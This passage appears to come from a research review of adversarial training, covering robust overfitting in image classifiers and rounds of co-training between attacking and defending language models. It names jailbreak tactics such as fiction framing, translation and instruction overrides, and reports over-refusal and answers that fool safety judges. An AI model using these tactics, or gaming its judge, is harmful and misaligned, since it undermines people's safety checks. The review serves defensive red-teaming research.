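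Developers should therefore also measure the loop's success rate on unseen pictures. The rate on training pictures keeps falling, which looks like steady progress, even after the same attack has started to succeed more often on unseen pictures.

The best remedy Rice and colleagues found was to stop training early. A plain PGD classifier saved at its best point had a robust error of 43.2%, close to the published 43.4% for TRADES, a newer method that balances accuracy on ordinary and attacked pictures. When they trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Much of the apparent progress in training methods after 2017 had therefore come from stopping at a good moment.

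Larger networks also overfitted, and smoother learning-rate schedules made the best result worse. Standard remedies, such as penalising large parameters and randomly altering training pictures, did no better than early stopping. Only training with additional unlabelled pictures beat early stopping at some points, but its results varied widely from epoch to epoch.

### Attacks outside the ball

The PGD experiments show good coverage only for the chosen ball. An attacker can make other changes, such as shifting or rotating a picture, covering part of it, or altering a few pixels by a large amount.

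Even two simple mathematical limits allow different attacks. An ℓ∞ limit restricts the largest change to any one value, while an ℓ2 limit restricts the total size of the change (the square root of the sum of squares). A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, and a common ℓ2 limit is 128 on the scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who spread the change evenly could move every value by only 2.3, which training against ℓ∞ attacks covers. The attacker could instead move a single value by 128, which that training doesn't cover because it is 16 times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8.

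Training at one perturbation size ε does not always protect a network at other sizes. Kurakin and colleagues, who trained against a single-step attack, found that a fixed ε made a network robust only to that ε, so they varied it at random. Mądry and colleagues, who trained against PGD, found that accuracy was as good or better against smaller attacks than those used in training. The results probably differ because PGD explores the inside of the ball of allowed perturbations and a single full-sized step does not. On MNIST, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell sharply once ε went slightly beyond the training value.

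Mądry and colleagues' MNIST classifier also kept considerable resistance to ℓ2 attacks, although it had trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. But MNIST may be a special case because its digits are nearly black and white. Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding every pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. A classifier that learns such a shortcut can do well against perturbations within the limit used in training and badly against others. Tramèr and colleagues report that strong ℓ∞ guarantees on simple tasks such as MNIST don't extend to kinds of attack left out of training.

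A developer can add other kinds of attack to the training data, but only those they think of. Coverage is then limited by the developer's list of attacks instead of by what the generator can produce.

### Hundreds of millions of generated pictures

If a shortage of pictures causes robust overfitting, generating more of them should help. Diffusion models, a type of image generator, can produce as many CIFAR-10-like pictures as a developer wants. In the text experiments the generated examples were the attacks themselves, but here they are new starting pictures, and PGD still calculates the attack on each one from the target's own gradients.

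*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work by Gowal, Wang and others that used up to 50 million generated pictures. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues raised this to 73.71%, a record at the time, with a larger network and 500 million training samples. Their classifier was 93.68% accurate on unaltered pictures, so generated data had also recovered much of the ordinary accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' classifier lost.

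More compute explains only part of the improvement. A network less than a third the size of Wang and colleagues', trained on more images with the same compute, reached 71.59%. The earlier network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Some apparent plateaus may therefore come from a poor balance between model size and the amount of data, and a developer who sees one should vary both before concluding that the loop has stopped working.

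To estimate how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on datasets of 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. They fitted the loss with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E also depend on picture quality, measured by how closely the generated pictures match real ones statistically. The fitted formula accurately predicted results for two sets of pictures that hadn't been used to fit it.

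Under this formula, returns from more compute diminish sharply. For one of the best generators, the predicted loss is 0.61 at 10²⁵ computing operations, thousands of times the compute used for the record model, and no amount of compute would bring it below 0.56. If the generated pictures perfectly matched real ones, that limit would fall to 0.48. Once compute is that large, better generators would therefore help more than further compute. Even with perfect pictures, the formula implies that accuracy under attack could not rise above around 90%.

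The ceiling is much less certain than the slow growth. The record model used a little over 10²¹ operations. Approaching the ceiling would take about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 current processors by the researchers' estimate. Over nine orders of magnitude, a small error in the fitted curve could become a large one. A second formula that fitted the data about as well put the floor for perfect pictures at 0.52 instead of 0.48. All the networks also belonged to one family, so a better design or training method could change the curve. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports gains in robustness from altering how strongly a network's internal signals respond, with a modest loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

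### Pictures that no longer match their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues also tested whether people could beat the accuracy ceiling the paper predicted. Their best classifier got 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified those attacked pictures themselves and, on average, got only about 64% right. If they would have classified all the remaining pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would have been 90.46%.

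The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they had changed so much that too few of the four participants (three people and GPT-4) could recognise the labelled class. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the attack had made the object look like something else, so most people made the same mistake as the classifier. Others no longer showed any clear object.

These pictures undermine the assumption that small changes keep labels correct. About 7% of the attacked test set had a doubtful label, but those cases made up 28% of the classifier's errors. That share would rise if the classifier improved on the valid pictures, consistent with the earlier argument about wrong labels. With the invalid pictures removed, the classifier's accuracy was 79.49% and the estimated human average was 96.46%. Preliminary results suggest that attacks during training also create invalid pictures, in which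 case the classifier is trained on some wrong labels.

The existence of invalid pictures is well supported, but the match at 90% between the predicted ceiling and human accuracy could be partly a coincidence. AutoAttack altered the pictures to fool this classifier, not people, so attacking a different classifier would produce different pictures and perhaps a different human score. The estimate also assumes that people would make no mistakes on the 7,371 pictures the classifier got right. Only three people, all from the research team, rated the pictures.

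### Counterexamples that become harder to find

A loop can avoid doubtful labels if it builds each picture from scratch. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, did this for a network that locates cars in road scenes. Their program placed one to three cars, chosen from 36 models, on one of 35 backgrounds. It varied the cars' positions and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and color. Because the program placed the cars, it recorded their exact positions as labels.

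The researchers began with 1,500 training pictures. In each cycle they rendered random scenes and kept the ones the detector did badly on, called counterexamples. They added half of these to the training data and saved the other half for testing. They trained several versions of the detector with different numbers of counterexamples and continued with the best one. The table gives the best version's precision, the average percentage of its detections that were real cars, after each cycle.

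| Detector | Ordinary scenes | Cycle 1 counterexamples | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5 | 69.6 | – | – |
| After cycle 1 | 98.8 | 82.0 | 59.2 | – |
| After cycle 2 | 99.0 | 86.5 | 82.2 | 53.1 |
| After cycle 3 | 99.7 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 87.9 |

Precision on ordinary scenes and the share of cars the detector found both rose every time. Generating counterexamples took about six hours in the first cycle, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. The researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours.

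The longer searches suggest that the detector improved. The generator can't have started producing a narrower range of scenes, because it drew them at random from the same fixed range in every cycle. If each cycle collected the same number of counterexamples, the increase from six to 26 hours implies that the share of scenes that defeated the detector fell by about three quarters. Dreossi and colleagues reasonably treat the growing difficulty of finding counterexamples as an informal measure of assurance, at least for scenes their program can render.

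But random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare errors. On the original detector, it found 103 errors in 10,000 tries. The researchers then found 329 in the same number of tries by focusing on scenes with features common in past errors, such as particular car models and backgrounds. A guided search might have made the fourth cycle much faster, so its slow progress doesn't show that few errors remained.

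Another sampling method, which adjusts its search based on the errors already found, produced harder scenes, on which the original detector's precision was 37%. One round of training on randomly sampled counterexamples raised precision on these scenes to 59%. The retrained detector's precision was 76% on new counterexamples from random sampling.

The best detector after cycle 3 also showed some forgetting, doing slightly worse than its predecessor on the counterexamples from the first two cycles. The other three versions from that cycle had a precision of 71–75% on the first set, compared with 86.5% for the previous detector, so choosing the best version hid most of the loss.

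The same program generated all the training and test scenes. Real roads have vehicles, weather and obstructions that the program couldn't draw, so running more cycles would not have shown how the detector handled them. Dreossi and colleagues left tests on real photographs to later work.

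## Language models trained against an attacking model, round by round

In the driving experiment, the program that drew the scenes stayed the same from cycle to cycle. If the generator is a language model, developers can train it along with the target, so that its attacks change as the target improves. Such a loop should take longer to run out of hard examples. Most of the targets in this section are chatbots, and the ones trained in these loops have 3 billion to 65 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

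### The game and its equilibrium

Co-training can be described as a two-player game. The generator writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a judge, usually another model, scores the answer. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, write the game as

min_A max_D E[ r(prompt, answer) ]

where A is the generator, D is the target and r is the judge's score. An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In their system, Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both roles.

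Their theorem is that if the players reach a Nash equilibrium, the target gives a safe answer to every possible prompt. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the players are at equilibrium but some prompt still gets an unsafe answer.
2. The generator could send that prompt every time and hold the score to −1. At equilibrium it is already doing as well as it can, so the score must be −1.
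3. The target could refuse every prompt, and a refusal never scores below 0.
4. Refusing everything would raise the target's score, so the players weren't at equilibrium after all.

The second step requires a generator that can write any prompt. A trained generator is much more limited, because it rewrites a fixed set of seed requests and loses reward if it changes their intent or drifts far from the original model's style. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that under such constraints the guarantee applies only to generators that satisfy them. Like the coverage argument, the theorem therefore doesn't apply to attacks the generator can't produce.

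The theorem also depends on the judge, since "safe" means only that the judge gave the answer a score of at least 0. If the judge overlooks some kind of harmful answer, the target can keep giving it at equilibrium.

The proof doesn't show that training ever reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues point out. They stopped after 200 training steps, by which point the target almost always gave harmless answers to its own generator's attacks. They take this as a sign that training had gone far enough, but a weak generator would produce the same result.

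The premise about refusals is easier to satisfy. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that gives a refusal of a harmless request 1 point for being safe and subtracts half a point for being unnecessary, so the refusal still scores above 0. However, a target that refused everything would also give only safe answers, so a guarantee of safety does not rule out over-refusal.

Wen and colleagues identify another gap. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the theorem guarantees safety only on average. Suppose a prompt gets an unsafe answer, worth −1, one time in ten and an answer worth 0.5 the rest of the time. Its average score is 0.35, which counts as safe.

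Their own theorem uses a stricter equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which the target gives its best answer to every prompt, including those the generator never sends. Every answer the target might give is then safe, provided that refusing is always an option and never scores below 0. But the proof assumes that the target already handles every prompt as well as possible, which is what the training is supposed to achieve, and it makes no use of the generator.

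### Going round in circles

Training the players in turn may never reach an equilibrium. For example, suppose two programs play rock–paper–scissors, and each learns the best reply to the other's current move. If the first plays rock, the second learns paper, the first learns scissors, and the second learns rock. The first then learns paper, the second learns scissors, and the first returns to rock, restarting the cycle. Each update turns a loss into a win, but after six updates neither program has improved. At equilibrium, each would choose among the three moves at random with equal probability.

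A training loop can cycle in this way if learning to resist one kind of attack makes the target forget how to resist another. The generator switches to the kind the target has forgotten, the target relearns how to resist it, and the target then becomes vulnerable to a different kind. The attack success rate would fall after each of the target's updates, just as it would if the target were becoming more robust overall.

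Training against past opponents helps. In rock-paper-scissors, if each program learns the best reply to the full record of the other's moves, it still switches moves from time to time, but each move's share of the record approaches a third. Game theorists call this fictitious play. In any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves, it brings the frequencies of each player's moves closer to an optimal strategy over time.

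For a classifier, the equivalent is to keep old attacks in the training data, as Deng and colleagues do, or to keep using old generators. *Adversarial reinforcement learning for large language model agent safety* (2025) defends against prompt injection with population-based training, as Liu and colleagues note, in which a player trains against a collection of opponents and not only the newest one. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, by contrast, train the target only against the current generator.

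Developers can detect cycling by testing every saved version of the target against every saved version of the generator. Wen and colleagues did this with 320 harmful requests. They report that the generator grew stronger early in training, the target adapted quickly, and the results then stabilized. This is some evidence against cycling, at least over a run of about 200 steps in which the two models took turns every 15 steps.

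### Four rounds of MART

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the clearest round-by-round records of co-training. Its generator and target both started from Meta's LLaMA 65B language model, with the same basic training in following instructions. The generator also trained on about 1,700 prompts that people had written to draw out unsafe answers.

In each round, the generator wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, and the target answered them. Two reward models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers went into the generator's training data, while answers that scored well on both measures went into the target's. The target therefore learned largely from prompts it had already answered well, except in the first and last rounds. In the first, the researchers also collected answers that the target gave when given a safety instruction,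 and in the last, they sampled several answers to each prompt.

The table shows the percentage of prompts that received an unsafe answer, according to the safety reward model.

| Source of test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's generator | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |
| The people who wrote the starting prompts | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
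| Anthropic's dataset | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |

Only the Anthropic prompts came from fully outside the loop, and they were a fixed collection that nobody had adapted to this target.

In round two, the generator's success rate rose slightly while the target improved on both sets of human-written prompts. The generator was improving about as fast as the target, and its attacks were still useful for training. In round four, the generator's success rate halved, but the success rate of Anthropic's prompts fell by only 0.4 points, after falls of 11.7, 5.1 and 2.7 points in the earlier rounds. With 2,312 prompts, the standard error is about half a point, so the last improvement may be due to chance.

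The formula for estimating the error floor gives 6.1%, 4.3% and 6.9% for the three possible sets of three consecutive rounds. These estimates are rough, but none is close to zero.

Ge and colleagues stopped after round four because the generator was producing too few successful attacks to train another round, though about 7% of the outside prompts still led to unsafe answers. They suggest that further progress would need attacks from other sources, such as people.

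They also tried generating attacks with GCG, the gradient-guided search that Howe and colleagues used. GCG drew the most unsafe answers at first but lost much of its effect after one round of training, and the resulting targets improved only modestly on the human-written prompts. The generator was clearly exhausted, since its attacks stopped working long before the target was robust to ordinary harmful requests.

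MART's progress was probably smaller than the reward model's scores suggest. The reward model both selected the training data and graded the results. On prompts from the original writers, the share of answers it flagged as unsafe fell by 85%, from 31.4% to 4.8%, while the share human raters judged unsafe fell by 54%, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The reward model therefore flagged more answers than the raters before training but fewer afterwards. On Anthropic's prompts, it flagged more both before and after. Most likely, the target learned to produce answers that the reward model scored as safe on prompts similar to those it had trained on.

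### Three rounds of CHASE

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, tested their target after every round on attacks that the training loop had not produced. The target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, and the generator was a 14-billion-parameter model from the Hermes family. They gave the generator no examples of known attacks. Its reward was the product of two scores, one for how detailed and convincing the target's answer was and one for how well it served the original request. A prompt therefore earned little reward if the target answered it only because it had lost its harmful purpose.

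The researchers hardened the target in two stages. They first used reinforcement learning to reward it for refusing, after which it refused 48% of the generator's previously successful attacks, up from none. They then sampled many answers from it, picked the best refusals, and trained it on these together with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

The tests used five published attacks on 200 harmful requests, half from the BeaverTails dataset and half from JailbreakBench. The table averages the two halves. The measure is the StrongREJECT score, which ranges from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully convincing and specific harmful answer.

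| Outside attack | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.667 | 0.508 | 0.346 | 0.248 |
| TAP | 0.538 | 0.270 | 0.132 | 0.086 |
| AutoDAN | 0.564 | 0.216 | 0.099 | 0.060 |
| PAP | 0.559 | 0.270 | 0.144 | 0.093 |
| Translation | 0.066 | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Mean | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |

The mean was 43% below its starting level after one round, 66% after two and 76% after three, so the reduction from each round shrank from 43 percentage points to 23 and then 10. PAIR, which adapts its prompts to the target's refusals, remained the most successful attack, but its score fell as much in round two as in round one. Translation was rarely effective at the start and became slightly more effective.

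The choice of training attacks made a large difference. Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated the first round's training with attacks from PAIR instead of CHASE's generator. PAIR's scores then fell by 72–87%, but the mean score of the other four attacks fell by only 9%, compared with 51% when the target was trained on CHASE's attacks. They attribute the difference to the generator's freedom from templates. However, they compared the generator with only one alternative, and a mixture of several known attacks might have done as well. The experiment also covers only one round, so it doesn't show whether retraining the generator helps.

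The target did much worse against live PAIR attacks than against recorded ones. In a standard JailbreakBench test, the target from round one never failed on direct harmful requests or on recorded PAIR and GCG attacks, but a set of handwritten jailbreaks succeeded 27.8% of the time. When the researchers ran PAIR against the target itself, it refused only 11% of the JailbreakBench requests. The two tests used different judges and measures, but a developer who had only the recorded PAIR attacks would have thought PAIR no longer worked.

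The target also became less useful. After one round, its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with most of the loss in mathematics, science and the humanities. It answered only 44% of the 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest, and 8% of those set in harmless contexts such as games and fiction. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the untrained model answered 92%. The trained target refused none of 100 everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset, but that dataset had also supplied the harmless examples for training.

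Markasserithodi and colleagues report these side effects only for round one. A target that refused everything would score zero against every attack in the table, so without the same measurements for rounds two and three, it isn't clear how much of the improvement in those rounds came from better judgement and how much from more refusals.

### Convergence or an exhausted generator

A score that can't go below zero must eventually improve by less each round, whatever the cause, so the shrinking gains don't by themselves show that the game is converging, which is how Markasserithodi and colleagues interpret them. The three rounds removed 43%, 40% and 29% of the score remaining at the start of each, so round two was nearly as effective as round one. Three rounds are also too few to locate a floor. The floor formula gives 0.04 from the first three mean scores and 0.08 from the last three, and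 if the final score were off by 0.01 in either direction, the second estimate could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.11.

The generator's attack success rate, the share of prompts that the target didn't refuse, rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and then 0.76. Over the same rounds, the average convincingness of the answers fell from 4.79 out of 5 to 2.83 and then 2.38. The target was refusing less often but giving answers of little use to an attacker. The StrongREJECT score, which takes both refusals and convincingness into account, fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22.

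Successful attacks that produce almost nothing harmful could also damage the training data. The loop trains the target to refuse prompts that got past it, so if those prompts no longer produce anything harmful, the target learns to refuse too much. Measurements of over-refusal in rounds two and three would show whether this happened, but they are missing.

At a true equilibrium, no attack should do better against the target than the generator's. PAIR outscored the generator at every stage, by 0.67 to 0.47 against the untrained target, 0.51 to 0.24 against the round-one target, and 0.35 to 0.22 against the round-two target. This assumes that the generator's published scores are for the target it was training against. The comparison is somewhat unfair because PAIR can revise a prompt several times and the generator may have had fewer attempts, but the target still had weaknesses that the generator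 wasn't finding.

Training on the generator's round-three attacks still lowered the scores of all five outside attacks, so the evidence best fits a generator that was falling behind but still producing useful training examples. Training a new generator from scratch against the final target would be a better test. If the new generator also failed, that would support convergence, and if it succeeded, that would mean the old one had got stuck. None of these projects reports such a test.

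Wen and colleagues come closest. In MAGIC, they used separate models for the two roles and trained the generator on examples of 20 rewriting strategies before co-training. After co-training, they compared the generator with an untrained model in the same role. Each rewrote 600 harmful requests once, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Target | Untrained generator | Co-trained generator |
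|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0 | 35.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.8 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after co-training | 10.5 | 9.0 |

The co-trained generator was a better attacker than the untrained one against every model except the one it had trained with. A low success rate during co-training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the generator has become weak in general. The target had adapted to this particular generator, but it had also learned some broader robustness, since the untrained generator's success rate against it fell from 37.3% to 10.5%.

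Outside attacks still succeeded much more often than the loop's own generator, which had a 9% success rate. In a separate test on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, Wen and colleagues ran five published attacks against the finished target. PAIR's success rate fell from 44% before training to 25% after, TAP's from 64% to 36%, and that of a newer version of AutoDAN from 75% to 55%. The requests were different and these attacks get more attempts, but the generator's 9% is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

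The improvement was smaller still in conversations with several turns. An attack program called X-Teaming, which could try ten strategies per request, succeeded on 95% of requests before training and 85% after. Individual strategies worked 51% of the time before training and 43% after.

### What retraining the generator adds

Updating the generator takes extra compute, which is justified only if it produces a better target than training on fixed attacks. Liu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-14B. They trained one version on a fixed set of prompts and another through self-play, and gave both some extra training on ordinary conversation. On adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, the untrained model gave harmful answers 74% of the time, the version trained on fixed prompts 51%, and the self-play version 37%. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks found online, both trained versions failed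 about 10% of the time.

The training prompts for both versions came from WildJailbreak, so its test prompts aren't fully independent of the training loop. For stronger outside tests, Liu and colleagues ran three adaptive attacks against self-play versions of three Qwen models. PAIR's success rate fell by 39–51% and X-Teaming's by 9–30%. They didn't run these attacks on the versions trained with fixed prompts, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from updating the generator.

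Both roles update at every step, so there are no separate rounds to compare, and the published results don't show whether the gains were shrinking. Some of the robustness also traded off against usefulness. Without the extra conversation training, the self-play model failed on only 27% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, but its win rate in a test of conversation quality fell from 37% to 21%. With the extra training, the win rate was 38%, but the failure rate rose to 37%.

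A generator facing a changing target also produced more varied attacks. Liu and colleagues compared it with a generator trained against a frozen target, using GPT-4o to sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. With the frozen target, 86.3% of the attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6. The self-play attacks also scored 17.8% higher on an automatic measure of differences in meaning. As was suggested for Wallace and colleagues' human writers, the likely reason is that an attacker has little incentive to find a new trick while the old one still works.

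It is less clear that this variety made the target more robust. In another version of self-play, the model attacked and answered without first reasoning in private. Its attacks were the least varied, but with Qwen2.5-14B the resulting target was about as robust. It failed on 31% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts and 3% of HarmBench's, compared with 27% and 5% for the version with private reasoning. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, the version without reasoning answered only 53% of harmless requests written to look like attacks, compared with 94% for the standard system. Private reasoning can also help the target directly, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of variety.

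Wen and colleagues found a different benefit from updating the generator. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report the percentages of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded and of harmless requests that the target answered.

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless lookalikes answered | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 |
| Frozen generator | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 |
| Updated generator | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 |

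The target trained against a frozen generator was harder to attack. Updating the generator mainly reduced over-refusal. Liu and colleagues' self-play model was more robust than their comparison model, but the comparison model was trained on fixed prompts without a generator. Together, the two experiments provide stronger evidence for training against a generator than for updating it.

### When the same kind of judge trains and grades

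Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier that supplied the reward during training, also scored many of MAGIC's strongest results. Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade answers to the same 320 HarmBench requests, with no attack applied. The table shows the percentage of answers each judge labeled harmful.

| Target | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| After Self-RedTeam | 4.7 | 19.4 |
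| After MAGIC | 1.9 | 13.4 |

The judges' results nearly matched for the untrained model but differed widely for the hardened ones. MAGIC removed 92% of harmful answers as measured by Qwen3Guard, but 48% as measured by GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues consider GPT-4o the more rigorous judge. Its threshold was also demanding, since an answer counted as harmful only if it scored the maximum of 5.

Overfitting to Qwen3Guard can't be the whole explanation for this gap. Self-RedTeam shows a similar gap after training with another classifier, WildGuard, and Liu and colleagues found that switching their training judge to Qwen3Guard improved most results even when WildGuard did the grading. Safety classifiers may miss some of the same harmful answers, in which case training against any of them could push a target toward those answers.

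Deng and colleagues' loop, which Liu and colleagues call DuoGuard, doesn't need this kind of judge. It trains a guard classifier, so it can check each verdict against the label that the generated text inherits from its seed text. Errors can still come from wrong labels, as they would from a judge's mistakes. The classifier was tested on texts from existing benchmarks outside the loop. Like the Anthropic prompts in MART, these texts weren't adapted to the finished model.

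## Measurements of how the attacks narrow

A generator's attacks can become less varied even while its target keeps changing. Liu and colleagues got more varied attacks from self-play than from training against a frozen target. But two projects at Microsoft, the second a reproduction of the first, found that generators trained to produce successful attacks still ended up repeating a few patterns.

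### Why rewarding success favors repetition

Both projects used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at one task. Suppose a generator writes 16 attacks for the same harmful goal and four succeed. Each success scores 1 and each failure scores 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average, 0.25, and divides by its standard deviation, 0.43, which gives each success an adjusted score of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the generator more likely to write the successful attacks and less likely to write the failed ones. A successful attack gets the same score whether it uses a new idea or varies an old one. If all 16 attacks succeed, every adjusted score is zero, so the scores don't train the generator to try a different approach.

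Small differences in success rate compound over repeated updates. Suppose a generator starts out using two framings equally often. Asking for the harmful content as part of a novel works 60% of the time, and asking for it as a translation works 40% of the time. If, as a simplification, each update multiplies a framing's share by its success rate and rescales the shares to 100%, the novel's share rises to 60% after one update, 88% after five and 98% after ten, even though translation still works 40% of the time. By then, about three-quarters of groups of 16 attacks contain no translation, so the generator would be slow to shift back if the target learned to resist novels and translation became the better attack.

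The narrowing also harms the target, which learns only from the attacks it receives. If it trains on 64 successful attacks per round at that point, about one of them will be a translation. This loss of coverage does not show up in the generator's success rate.

### Thrillers and crime novels

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first project's method, AdvGRPO, which trains a generator against a fixed target and then alternates between updating the generator and the target. To study the variety of attacks, the researchers trained three generators for 200 steps each against a fixed target, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and had each write eight attacks per harmful goal. The ordinary generator almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel.

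The other two generators used published methods for keeping word choice more random. One method rewards randomness in the first five tokens of an attack, where the approach usually becomes clear. The other, OPEFO, rebalances each update so that randomness stays steady. In the table, less word overlap and more distance in meaning indicate greater variety.

| Training | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Word overlap | Distance in meaning |
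|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.9 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Randomness bonus | 73.4 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 83.8 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

With the bonus, some attacks used documentaries, screenplays and training courses instead of novels, but every attack still placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional scenario. Making the bonus 50% larger made the text incoherent. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a remedy has to reward new strategies, because new wording alone changes little.

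These figures don't show how much variety training removed, because the same test wasn't run on an untrained generator. Part of the reward was for following the strategy in a single fixed instruction, which may have narrowed the attacks further.

The results for the co-trained targets fit the idea that training on a narrow range of attacks makes a model resistant only to a similarly narrow range. The table shows the percentage of attacks from three outside collections that got a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B.

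| Target | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 |
| Co-trained with a 7B generator | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 |
| Co-trained with a 14B generator | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 |

The target trained with the larger generator did much better on WildJailbreak but hardly better on DAN, the collection of jailbreaks found online. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that narrow attacks may explain the weak DAN result, which is plausible but untested. Another co-training method, AdvGame, brought the DAN figure down to 10.3%, but the comparison doesn't include a measure of how varied AdvGame's attacks were. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

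The researchers kept the version of the target from when the generator's reward leveled off. They believed further training would improve neither model and would risk fitting the target to a narrow set of attacks.

### Attack Diversity Retention

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, supplied the missing comparison with an untrained generator. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) relies on a model that turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each harmful goal b, d_b(u) is the average distance between all pairs of attacks that the generator writes for that goal after u updates. Then

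ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

An ADR of 1 means the generator's attacks are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.75 means a quarter of the spread is gone. In one run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, which gives an ADR of 0.60. ADR compares only attacks that share a goal, because otherwise a generator that used one template for everything would look varied just by changing the subject.

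The generator was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In each of 12 rounds, Tava updated the generator twice and the target once. Each generator update used 1,536 new attacks on 96 goals and rewarded only success. The target then trained on up to 64 successful attacks, learning to prefer a short refusal over the harmful answer it had given.

The table shows ADR and attack success for three runs, measured on 26 goals that the generator hadn't trained on. Attack success is the percentage of goals for which the first attack got a harmful answer from the original, unhardened target.

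| Round | Run 1: ADR | Success | Run 2: ADR | Success | Run 3: ADR | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 42 | 0.84 | 4 | 0.79 | 35 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 92 | 0.77 | 38 | 0.79 | 58 |
| 12 | 0.63 | 85 | 0.61 | 58 | 0.63 | 77 |

All three generators lost 37% to 39% of their spread while their attacks became far more successful. Run 1 achieved two fewer of the 26 goals in round 12 than in round eight.

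The attacks didn't narrow at once. ADR rose to 1.41 after the first update in run 1 and to 1.66 after the second update in run 2, so early training made those generators' attacks more varied. ADR also fluctuated later, recovering in run 1 from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again. A developer who measured variety only once, or stopped after four rounds, could easily have missed the decline.

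The generators also improved against the target as it trained, with their typical success rate rising from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three. The target never caught up, so a generator could keep using attacks that already worked, which may be why co-training didn't preserve variety here. In Liu and colleagues' self-play, the target almost always resisted its generator's attacks by the end, which would have made repeating them less rewarding.

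### Longer attacks and different tactics

Some of the decline in ADR comes from the attacks getting longer. Longer attacks tend to lie closer together in the embedding, even before training, and by the end the attacks in the three runs were 1.9, 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length. Tava therefore compared pairs of attacks only with pairs of similar length. The final ADRs became 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so length accounts for about a fifth of the apparent decline. The correction is probably incomplete, because in two runs nearly all the late attacks fell into the longest length band, which had no upper limit. With this correction, the final 95% intervals all lie below 1, but none lies entirely below 0.75, the threshold Tava had set in advance for the uncorrected measure.

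A program also sorted the successful attacks into seven tactics, with these percentages for the three runs combined:

| Tactic | Untrained | First three updates | Last three updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction or hypothetical | 0 | 14 | 63 |
| Change of format, such as a translation or list | 65 | 53 | 16 |
| Override of earlier instructions | 30 | 17 | 8 |
| Harmless-looking backstory | 0 | 10 | 11 |
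| All others | 5 | 5 | 2 |

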